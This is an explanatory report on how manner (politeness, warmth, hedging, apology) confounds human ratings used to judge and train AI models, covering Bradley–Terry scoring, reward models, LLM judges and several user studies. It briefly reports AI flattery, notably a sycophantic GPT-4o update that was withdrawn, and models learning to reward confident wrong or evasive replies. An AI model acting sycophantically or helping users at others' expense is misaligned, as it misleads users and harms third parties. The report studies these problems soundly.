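# Politeness, hedging and deference as confounds in human judgments of AI alignment

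## How people rate AI models and what a confound is

Human preference ratings are people's comparisons or scores of replies from AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use them to rank models and train new ones. A developer can check a model's answer to a sum or a chess problem, but there is usually no answer key for advice, explanations or help with an awkward email, so someone has to read the reply and judge its quality. These ratings also provide much of the evidence about alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its users, its makers or society would want.

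Readers take in a reply's advice together with its tone, confidence, length and layout, and a single rating covers all of these. Bad advice worded kindly may therefore get a higher rating than good advice worded in an irritating way.

### Ratings and raters

A preference rating is either a person's choice between two replies to the same prompt or a score for one reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common formats. Raters comparing two replies often use a five-point scale that runs from strongly preferring reply A, through a tie, to strongly preferring reply B. An eight-point version doesn't allow ties. Raters scoring a single reply typically use a scale from 1 (wrong or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent). Developers who train on paired choices mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply the rater preferred.

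Paired choices vary less from rater to rater than scores do, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of disagreement among raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe the two formats as related but distinct judgments. Neither format records the rater's reasons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) write in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts, and that fluency is much quicker to judge than factual accuracy.

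Many raters are paid annotators. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with three to five raters per sample. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another dataset, with 3,603 annotators in five countries who were paid $28 to $90 an hour. They were instructed to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. Ratings look the same whether raters are applying someone else's rubric or reporting their own taste.

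Ordinary users rate models too. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models stay anonymous until the vote is in. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models. Chatbots also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks during ordinary use.

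Other raters are experts. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 annotators with a software background chose between paired code snippets that differed in features such as the number of comments. Companies also have in-house testers, who don't always agree with the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small trial liked an update to the model GPT-4o, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment and released the update, but began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

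### From ratings to scores

Thousands of separate choices have to become one score per reply, or one per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Each reply has a score *s*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

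The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1, the gap is 1. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give an even split, and a gap of 2 gives a split of 88 to 12. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the split.

In practice, an analyst uses the formula in reverse, observing that 73% of raters chose A and inferring a gap of 1. The formula doesn't include their reasons for choosing A, so accuracy and charm produce the same gap if they win the same share of votes.

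A reward model automates this scoring. It is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. Training uses pairs of replies in which a person chose one over the other, and adjusts the model to make those choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so choices the model gave a low probability change it more.

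In Lambert's outline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to answer questions, then collect preference ratings and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The finished model can pick up whatever raters rewarded, knowingly or not, and the optimisation may amplify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, unlike the labels in a mathematics dataset, because a labeler may reward a confident reply that is wrong.

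Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores replies in place of a person. The judge receives instructions, the user's question and the replies, and returns a verdict. One influential prompt, which Lambert reprints, lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth among the criteria and tells the judge to ignore the replies' length and order, evidently to keep both from biasing the verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early tests that found over 80% agreement between strong judges and people on general chat. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

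Agreement with people is a limited test of an LLM judge. It can show where the judge's preferences differ from people's, but it can't detect a human weakness that the judge has copied. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has this limit because it defines bias as any systematic preference that human readers don't share. On 30 pairs with equivalent content, two people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, and four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that.

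### Conduct and manner

In this report, conduct is what a reply does or recommends. Manner is how the reply is written: its tone, courtesy, confidence, length and layout. Norm adherence is whether the conduct meets a stated moral, social or behavioural standard. Without a stated standard, two people can agree that a reply is "good" and mean different things by it.

Separating conduct from manner is harder than it sounds. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day, one blunt and one warm, but the replies also give different advice. The blunt one recommends practicing several times and getting some sleep, while the warm one recommends practicing once and choosing one or two main points. A rater who picks the warm reply may just prefer its advice.

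A cleaner example holds the advice fixed while the tone changes. A user presented a colleague's work as their own. The colleague has complained, and the user asks an AI model how to answer. The norm at stake is that people should get credit for their work. (Some norms govern manner itself, but this one does not.) Here are four possible replies:

| | Tells the user to give credit | Helps the user avoid giving credit |
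|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | That sounds like a hard conversation, and I'm sorry you're facing it. Tell your colleague the work was theirs, and write to everyone who was at the meeting to say so. | That sounds like a hard conversation, and I'm sorry you're facing it. Tell your colleague it was a team effort, and move the conversation on to what you both do next. |
| **Blunt** | This is not complicated, so stop putting it off and answer them. Tell your colleague the work was theirs, and write to everyone who was at the meeting to say so. | This is not complicated, so stop putting it off and answer them. Tell your colleague it was a team effort, and move the conversation on to what you both do next. |

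Each reply is 31 words long. The two warm replies share an opening sentence, as do the two blunt ones, and the advice is worded identically within each column.

### What makes a feature a confound

A confound is a feature that affects the rating and also varies with the quality being measured, so that an observer mistakes the feature's effect for the quality's. Both conditions are necessary. If raters love warmth but warm and blunt replies are equally honest, warmth doesn't bias the comparison between honest and evasive advice. Nor does it bias the comparison if evasive replies tend to be warmer but raters don't care about warmth.

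Now suppose a study uses only two of the four replies, the warm evasive one and the blunt honest one, and 73% of raters choose the warm evasive reply. It's tempting to conclude that people want help in dodging blame. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a reply's score is the sum of *c* points for giving credit and *w* points for warmth. The warm evasive reply then scores *w* and the blunt honest reply scores *c*. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the study has established that *w* − *c* = 1, and that is all it has established. Very different raters fit:

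| Raters | *c* | *w* | Choose warm evasive over blunt honest | Choose warm honest over warm evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care only about warmth | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Care about credit, and still more about warmth | 2 | 3 | 73% | 88% |
| Prefer evasion, indifferent to warmth | −1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

A developer ought to respond to these groups quite differently, but the 73% doesn't show which group did the rating. The last column would, because it compares two replies with the same manner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning to test reward models and LLM judges. Simple correlations can mix the effects of several features, so the paper uses counterfactual pairs, which are two replies that differ mainly in one feature and otherwise match as closely as possible.

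Asking raters about credit separately from overall quality helps less than one might hope. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark specific kinds of error in replies, some of which a model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked these mismatched replies as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their judgment of relevance had apparently affected their judgment of accuracy. The models in that experiment are old now, but it exposed a weakness in the raters rather than the models.

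### Random error and honest disagreement

Adding raters won't fix the two-reply study either, because it reduces random rater error but doesn't remove a confound. Random error arises because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a real favourite and picks it with the same probability every time, a 68% repeat rate corresponds to picking the favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Five such raters with the same favourite will pick it by majority vote about 94% of the time. But if ten thousand people compare the warm evasive reply with the blunt honest one, the 73% result becomes more precise and the study still can't separate *w* from *c*.

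Inconsistency in real ratings doesn't always average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one annotator who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which looks like plain noise. They also found that when people rated the harmfulness of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. These differences can cancel out if rewording raises some people's ratings and lowers others', but wording becomes a confound if it moves most ratings in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues do report a systematic difference between annotators, with the less consistent half giving harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Some of that may be arithmetic, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little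 room to be inconsistent.

Raters can also disagree because they hold different values. One rater may think the user should at least write to everyone at the meeting, while another may think a private apology is enough and anything more is needlessly humiliating. Neither has made a mistake, and each would probably give the same answer again next week. Averaging their ratings produces a number that matches neither view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. This kind of disagreement shows up as a stable split between raters, but a confound can be present even when every rater agrees.

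The two can also overlap, because people prefer different manners. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed over which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved things like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. So when a study finds that warmth has no effect on average, raters may have been indifferent to it, or some may have liked it about as much as others disliked it.

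## When manner is a confound and when it is part of good conduct

The norm about giving a colleague credit has nothing to do with tone, so warmth can only interfere with judging whether a reply follows it. Many other norms do concern tone. A doctor who delivers a terminal diagnosis in the voice of a train station announcement behaves badly even if the information is accurate, and a judgment adjusted for tone would leave out that fault.

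Manner can play three roles in a rating. It can be a *confound*, like warmth in the advice about credit. It is a *component* when the norm is about manner, as with the doctor. It is *evidence* when it tends to accompany replies that meet the norm. For example, someone with no time to check a tax calculation may judge it by how careful the reply sounds, which is partly justified if careful-sounding replies contain fewer mistakes.

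The same feature can be evidence for a rater and a confound for an analyst studying that rater. If carefully worded answers are more often correct, a rater who goes by wording will pick more of the correct calculations, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the rater can spot arithmetic errors.

### The counterfactual test

Manner is a component of a norm if changing a reply's manner, while keeping what it does the same, can change whether it meets the norm. A blunt rewrite of the warm, honest reply still gives the colleague credit, so warmth is not a component of that norm. If the doctor gives the same diagnosis gently, the verdict on the doctor changes, so manner is a component there. Raters might change their votes in both cases, so the test must depend on whether the reply meets the norm, not on which reply raters prefer.

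The test can't show whether manner is evidence of norm adherence, because careful wording doesn't itself make a sum correct. Finding out requires checking whether manner and norm adherence go together across many replies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this for length, using 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A rater who liked long replies would therefore have avoided some undeserved endorsements by luck. This cue is fragile, though, because the difference shrank to 15 characters and was no longer reliable when the researchers used the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts instead.

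Raters learned most of their cues from other people, and those cues may not apply to machines. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, measuring how closely each turn matched the previous one in vocabulary, style, emotion and courtesy. Softeners such as hedges, apologies and "please" were associated with closer matching between people, but with less matching when ChatGPT produced them. Matching someone's language is not the same as treating them well, and the human conversations were chats between equals, unlike much of what people ask ChatGPT to do. Still, it would be rash to assume that courtesy indicates the same thing in a machine as in a colleague.

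### A formal definition

Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature precisely. Let x be the prompt, y the reply, and R(x, y) the true reward, meaning how good the reply really is. List the reply's surface features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, hedging and politeness. Feature φ_i is spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are fixed,

E[R(x, y) | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] is the same for every value of φ_i.

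E is the average over a chosen set of prompts and replies. So politeness is spurious if, among replies that answer the same prompt and match on every other listed feature, the polite ones are on average as good as the rest. A feature that fails this condition is "structurally relevant".

For the advice about credit, let R be 1 if the reply tells the user to give credit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer collects 100 replies:

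| | Tells the user to give credit | Helps the user avoid giving credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 10 | 40 |
| **Blunt** | 40 | 10 |

If warmth is the only feature on the list, it is structurally relevant, because the average reward is 0.2 for warm replies and 0.8 for blunt ones. If the list also includes "tells the user to give credit", warmth becomes spurious, because every reply that does so gets a reward of 1 and every other reply gets 0, whether warm or blunt. If there were 25 replies for each combination of manner and advice, warmth would be spurious even as the only feature on the list. Whether warmth is labelled spurious therefore depends on the set of replies and the list of features as well as on warmth itself.

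The example also shows that, under this definition, evidence can lose its relevance as more facts are listed. Bluntness was a useful sign of honest advice only until the list included the advice itself. A component of good conduct doesn't lose its relevance this way, so the doctor's tone would still matter whatever else we learned about the diagnosis.

The definition fails if the set contains only the warm evasive reply and the blunt honest one. Once we fix whether the reply gives credit, warmth cannot vary, so it trivially counts as spurious. By the same reasoning, giving credit also counts as spurious, which is absurd. Lamparth and colleagues rule this out by assuming that almost every reply has a counterpart that differs in one feature and matches in the rest. They concede that this assumption is doubtful for real text, since a very short reply has no room for many exclamation marks. Experimenters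 who write counterfactual pairs supply the missing counterparts themselves.

Real features also tend to be mixtures. Length, for example, can improve a reply by making it more complete, but it can also come with hedging or flattery. The definition will usually class such a feature as relevant without separating the useful part from the rest. A developer who removes all of the feature's influence may therefore remove something of value. Lamparth and colleagues also showed in training runs that penalising one feature can push a model towards another.

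Preference ratings alone can't show which features are spurious. Researchers have to vary the features deliberately or decide, independently of the ratings, what good conduct requires.

### What politeness changes

Holding conduct fixed while changing manner assumes that the two can be separated, and theorists of conversation have found the boundary hard to draw. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity governed by four groups of maxims. Speakers are expected to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), to avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), to stay relevant (Relation), and to be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly (Manner).

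Manner in Grice's sense is about being easy to follow, and doesn't include courtesy. He mentions "Be polite" only in passing, as one of the aesthetic, social and moral maxims that speakers also observe. He remarks that a long-winded speaker would generally attract milder criticism than one who says something they believe to be false, so raters who punish wordiness more than falsehood reverse his ranking.

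Grice used the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without saying it. For example, someone asked how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank might answer that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but the listener will wonder whether he is. An edit that seems to change only the wording can likewise change what a reader infers.

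In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) draw mainly on Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and English in England and the United States to build a model of politeness that they hold to be universal. The model rests on *face*, a person's public self-image. The University of Southampton's teaching text *social interaction and face* distinguishes positive face, the wish to be liked and agreed with, from negative face, the wish to act without interference or imposition. Criticism threatens a listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face.

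The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) presents a tree of strategies for a speaker who has something face-threatening to say. The speaker can say it baldly or with redress, meaning friendliness or deference that offsets the damage. They can also hint "off record", so that nobody can hold them to a particular meaning, or keep quiet.

In the credit example, the blunt honest reply is bald and the warm honest reply has redress. An off-record reply might hint, "People usually remember who did what." A reply that withholds the advice might discuss the user's stress instead. Raters could easily find the other three politer than the blunt reply, but only redress leaves the advice intact, because a hint may not get the colleague any credit and withholding the advice won't. When a study reports that raters liked "polite" replies, it matters which of these strategies the replies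 used.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned the conflict between honesty and kindness into a formula. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each thing Ann might say, w, has a utility:

U(w) = ω_inf · ln P(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V | w] + ω_pres · U_pres(w) − C(w)

Here, s is the poem's true quality, from zero to three hearts, and P(s | w) is the probability Bob gives to that quality after hearing w. The first term is high when Ann's words lead Bob to the truth. E[V | w] is the number of hearts Bob expects after hearing w, so the second term is high when the words please Bob. U_pres measures how well the words make Ann look like someone with a particular mix of honesty and kindness, and C is a penalty for longer phrases. The ω weights set how much each goal matters.

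An example with invented numbers, and without the last two terms, shows the trade-off. The poem deserves zero hearts. If Ann says "terrible", Bob puts 80% on zero hearts and 20% on one. If Ann says "amazing", Bob puts 5% on zero, 15% on two and 80% on three, so he expects 2.7 hearts. With a weight of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, "terrible" scores −0.14 and "amazing" −1.86, so Ann tells the truth. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, "terrible" scores 0.07 and "amazing" 0.99, so Ann lies.

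To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would be most likely to say if Ann wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both, they turned to phrases like "wasn't terrible". The full formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the answers, and versions without the self-presentation term failed to capture the taste for "wasn't terrible". The fitted weight on kindness was 0.02 when Ann's goal was to inform and 0.31 when it was to be kind. (Comparing the weight on kindness with the weight on information is riskier, because the model measures the two in different units.)

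In this model, Ann can please Bob only by making him think the poem was better. Changing "was terrible" to "wasn't terrible" therefore changes her conduct as well as her manner, because Bob learns less. "I hate to say this, but it was terrible" comes much closer to changing only her manner, as the counterfactual test requires.

### Four hard cases

Manner is easiest to recognize as part of good conduct in a condolence. If a user writes that their father has died, two replies might list the same practical steps, one after a few gentle words and the other in a cold, impersonal style. The second reply fails the user even though every step is correct. But gentleness is the only aspect of manner that good conduct requires here, and raters may be responding to something else. If they prefer an eloquent message to a clumsy one that is just as gentle, eloquence can confound a study of compassion.

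Apologies are harder to classify because "sorry" can admit a mistake or be filler. Suppose a model told a user that a train left at 9:40 when it left at 9:10, and the user missed it. "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time" admits the mistake, and without it the reply would no longer meet the norm that people should own up to the harm they cause. If the model made no mistake and opens with "Sorry for any confusion!", removing the apology makes no moral difference. A study that counts apology words would score the two replies alike, even though only the first apology is part of the model's conduct. The filler apology is manner, and it becomes a confound if raters mistake it for taking responsibility.

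Whether a hedge is right depends on what the speaker knows. If a user asks whether a bus runs after midnight, and the only timetable the model can find is two years old, the model faces what Grice describes as a clash, where the speaker can't be as informative as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. "Probably, but check" is an honest answer, and leaving out "probably" would overstate the evidence. But saying that Paris is "probably" the capital of France understates the evidence, and may leave the reader looking for a reason to doubt it.

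So expressed confidence should match the evidence, and counting hedges is a poor way to measure that match. An analyst who pools the bus question with the Paris question might find that hedging makes no difference on average, even though it improved one reply and made the other worse. The definition from Lamparth and colleagues avoids this mistake because it only compares replies to the same prompt.

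The same form of address can follow a norm in one setting and break one in another. Korean speakers choose verb endings that reflect their standing relative to the listener, so a student who uses casual endings with a professor is being rude even if the message is only that the library is open. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, distinguishes politeness as a strategic device from politeness as social indexing, which covers cases like this one. Theories that treat politeness as a strategy have some trouble explaining such cases. Locher and Watts (2005) object that Brown and Levinson explain only how speakers soften threats to face, and the student has no threat to soften. The formula from Yoon and colleagues also lacks a term for required forms. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* adds one, combining a speaker's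 own goals with what the community expects.

The deference that a Korean professor expects may come across as servile to a Californian student when translated into English. Manner is part of good conduct in both places, but the same deference can count in a speaker's favour in one and against them in the other. Teaching material from Lancaster University gives the similar example of loud and aggressive behaviour, which some groups value highly and others don't. The counterfactual test therefore needs to specify the community as well as the norm.

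### The argument from preference

Some people would reject the whole project of separating manner from conduct. If alignment means giving people what they want, and people want warmth, then warm replies are better aligned and there is nothing to correct. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as people want.
2. What people want is what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts.
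3. Many people who know the relevant facts choose replies partly for their manner.
4. So replies with that manner are, to that extent, better aligned.
5. So a preference for manner can't be an error.

This argument has considerable merit. The user has to live with the model's tone, and researchers who strip out the warmth may just be substituting their own taste. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people to choose between feedback written by people and feedback written by language models, and they chose the models' feedback in 66% of trials. Zhao and Hawkins worry that the models hedged and kept their distance where people would have built rapport, and that users might find this cold. A defender of the argument can reply that the evaluators evidently didn't mind. And when two replies give the same advice, choosing the warmer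 one is surely no mistake.

But even if we accept step 5, the ratings are no easier to interpret, because a confound can mislead the analyst even when the raters are reasonable.

The second step causes more trouble, because ratings are seldom the informed choices it describes. People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they have acted on the advice. Bob may enjoy hearing that the poem was amazing, then regret the praise after entering the poem in a competition. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version of their model in which speakers think about the future could help explain why it is often kind to be informative. Confident wording can also persuade a rater that a false answer is true, in which case the rater's preference for that answer isn't informed.

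The defender can fairly answer that later preferences don't automatically outrank earlier ones. Someone who is grieving may want comfort more than information, and may be right to. But we then have to decide case by case which preference should count, and a thumbs-up given at the time of reading records only the immediate one.

Informed people also disagree about which reply is best, even when they share a rubric. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate identical replies. Agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks.

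The most serious objection is that a reply can affect people who don't rate it. The colleague whose work the user presented never sees the conversation. The user may know every relevant fact, think it over for a month, and still prefer the evasive reply because it protects their reputation. Better information wouldn't change that preference, because it doesn't rest on an error. Flattering advice has the same problem when it sends someone into a quarrel convinced that they are blameless.

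The argument then depends on who the "people" in its first step are. If they are the model's users, a model that helps them at someone else's expense counts as aligned. If they are everyone the reply affects, the first step is much more plausible, but a user's rating is only part of the evidence, and the colleague should have been asked too.

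## Politeness, warmth and apology

Courtesy markers are conventional phrases, such as "please", "thank you" and "happy to help", that a writer can usually add or delete without changing a reply's advice. Warmth is the broader impression of friendliness and goodwill that a reply gives. The two often go together, but a bank's letter refusing a mortgage can be courteous without being warm. An apology expresses regret and may also admit fault or explain what went wrong.

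Agreement is a matter of conduct, and is different from politeness, warmth or apology. Suppose a user plans to lend their savings to a cousin. The reply "I can tell how much your cousin means to you, and I still wouldn't lend him the money" is warm but disagrees, while "Correct. Lend it." agrees without warmth.

Compliments blur the distinction between warmth and endorsement, because "What a generous idea!" is warm partly by endorsing the idea. Zhao and Hawkins count compliments as *positive politeness* and hedging and indirectness as *negative politeness*, matching the two kinds of face described by Brown and Levinson. A study that scores replies for politeness in this sense will therefore measure some praise and hedging as well as courtesy.

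### Friendly wording and preference

Zhao and Hawkins found that people preferred model-written feedback to human-written feedback in 66% of trials, which might suggest that people favor polite wording. They reused the scenarios and heart ratings from the study by Yoon and colleagues, but had 156 people write feedback in their own words. Three language models wrote feedback for the same scenarios, with instructions to keep it short so that the lengths would be comparable. Then 156 evaluators chose between the human and model feedback.

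The models hedged more than people about good performances. But the mix of politeness strategies differed only slightly, and not statistically significantly, between the replies that evaluators chose and those they rejected. A classifier could tell human from model writing with 83% accuracy, but it could tell chosen from rejected replies with only 54% accuracy, which is close to guessing. So evaluators liked the models' feedback, but the experiment doesn't establish that they liked it for its politeness.

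Zhao and Hawkins guess that some evaluators ignored the scenario and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Their own results count somewhat against this. In other trials, evaluators chose between two model-written replies, one written for the stated number of hearts and one for a different number. They picked the right one about 76% of the time, so they must have been paying some attention to the scenario. The models' lead over human writers was also largest, at 72%, when the speaker's goal was to be accurate rather than kind.

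Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, tested whether friendliness affected people's choices between replies in three existing datasets. They kept open-ended questions in English for which the two replies were similar in meaning, and used software to score each reply on nine features of style. Friendliness had a reliable effect in only one dataset, where an increase in it raised the odds of a reply being chosen by 28.9%, which would turn an even split into 56 to 44. Richness of information raised the odds by 88.6% in the same dataset.

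Two replies with similar meanings can still differ in many ways, so people may have preferred the friendlier ones for some other reason. People may also differ in how much friendliness they want. In a follow-up with only ten participants, Chevi and colleagues found weak evidence that more extraverted users preferred less of it.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned how friendly a chatbot was. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. A chatbot called NAVI gave directions in a friendly style to 155 of them and in a direct style to 157. Both versions followed the same route. Another 158 participants clicked through written instructions instead. Afterwards, the chatbot users answered 19 questions about their satisfaction with the conversation, with possible total scores from 19 to 133.

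The friendly version averaged 101.9 and the direct version 95.9. The difference is statistically reliable, but style accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. Style had no reliable effect on how natural or helpful participants found NAVI, or on whether they would rather have asked a person. Yet 76% of participants with the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct version.

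This difference in success casts some doubt on the satisfaction result, because a warm tone doesn't give users directions to the embassy. The developers told the friendly version to patiently repeat the directions to a confused user and to give local tips, while they told the direct version to be curt and not to suggest any follow-up. The friendly version may therefore have been more helpful as well as warmer. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the six points could reflect a dislike of curtness as much as a liking for warmth.

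Derner and colleagues suggest that friendliness kept people engaged with the task. That is possible, but participants sent about the same number of messages to both versions, which gives the idea little support.

In a study by Derner and colleagues, people who found the embassy were not reliably more satisfied with the chatbot conversation than people who didn't. The researchers never told participants whether they had picked the right building, so the ratings could hardly reflect success, and the result is weak evidence that satisfaction has little to do with a chatbot's usefulness. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others and less likely to find the embassy. The group with no chatbot found it most often.

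### Preferred replies that sound less human

If friendliness helps at all, one might expect people to prefer replies that sound like a person talking. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite. They devised a score called HumT, which measures whether a text sounds more like something a person would say or something from an impersonal source. For a text *s*, the score is

HumT(s) = ln [ (P("He said s") + P("She said s")) / P("It said s") ]

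P is the probability that GPT-2, an old language model, assigns to each phrase. If the "he" and "she" versions together are twice as probable as the "it" version, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below zero. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text.

Cheng and colleagues applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In all five, the preferred replies sounded less human on average. The differences were small, with the largest, about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values. When the user's message was a greeting, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

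Sounding human and sounding warm only partly overlap. Cheng and colleagues measured warmth much as they measured human-like tone (HumT), by comparing phrases such as "The friend said" with phrases such as "The stranger said". In model replies, HumT had a correlation of 0.87 with social closeness but only 0.45 with warmth, so HumT and warmth share about a fifth of their variation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Text scores high on HumT when it sounds like a particular individual and often uses "I". Analytical prose and long words lower the score, so an encyclopedia article would score low without being rude.

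This doesn't remove the conflict with the evidence for friendliness, because the preferred replies scored lower on warmth too. A better explanation is that the replies differed in much more than tone. When one user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the rejected reply was "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred reply began listing methods. In another rejected reply, the model gave its age as 30. Voters had good reasons unrelated to warmth for rejecting both. The score also covers only the opening of a reply, which makes it particularly sensitive to the pleasantries that models tend to put there.

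An experiment in the same paper came closer to isolating tone. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, then had people compare its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable". Others found the new version "less wordy", and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it had no feelings.

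The results may be compatible, because people can appreciate a considerate reply and still dislike padding or pretended emotion. Some kinds of politeness, such as the hedging in the feedback Zhao and Hawkins studied, also make a writer sound more distant from the reader.

### Apologies

Language models apologise often, and the complaint about an AI pretending to be sorry raises the question of what people want from these apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) compared three kinds. A *rote* apology is a bare "I'm sorry". An *explanatory* apology adds an explanation of how the mistake happened. An *empathic* apology begins "I'm so sorry" and focuses on the harm to the user.

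The categories draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, recognising the victim as a moral agent and committing to reform. A recorded message that apologises to callers on hold for the delay has hardly any of them.

The 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot in a mistake. In one, it seems to have got the time of a reservation wrong. In another, it cites a paper that doesn't exist. In the third, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, and every pair appeared for every mistake.

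| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory beat empathic, and both beat rote |
| Invented citation | No reliable differences |
| Gender bias | Empathic beat both of the others, which did not reliably differ |
| All three combined | Explanatory beat empathic, and both beat rote |

The preference for explanations reflects their content as well as their manner. After the invented citation, the explanatory apology told Alice that the chatbot doesn't check its answers as it writes them, which is useful because it might stop her from trusting the next citation. The reservation conversation separates manner from content better, because the empathic apology adds to the rote one only that the mix-up might have been confusing and inconvenient, which Alice presumably knew. People still preferred the empathic apology, but it was also longer, which could partly explain the result.

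In the bias conversation, the explanatory apology blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Across all the conversations, about 12% of the people who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or shifted blame. The empathic apology acknowledged that a biased recommendation can unfairly limit people's choices. This arguably made it a better apology as well as a kinder one, so the raters who chose it may have been judging conduct. But 61% of those who chose a rote apology gave its brevity as a reason.

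Ashktorab and colleagues found that participants who saw less capacity for thought and feeling in chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies. People who enjoy chatting with chatbots also favoured them. Apparently someone can like a sympathetic apology without believing that the chatbot feels any sympathy.

The experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues doesn't show whether an apology would earn credit if the chatbot didn't correct its mistake. All three apologies came with the same successful correction, which Alice always accepted with thanks. A conversation in which the chatbot stuck to its mistake was used only to check that participants were paying attention. No version corrected the mistake without apologising, so the results rank the three apologies but don't show whether any of them was better than none.

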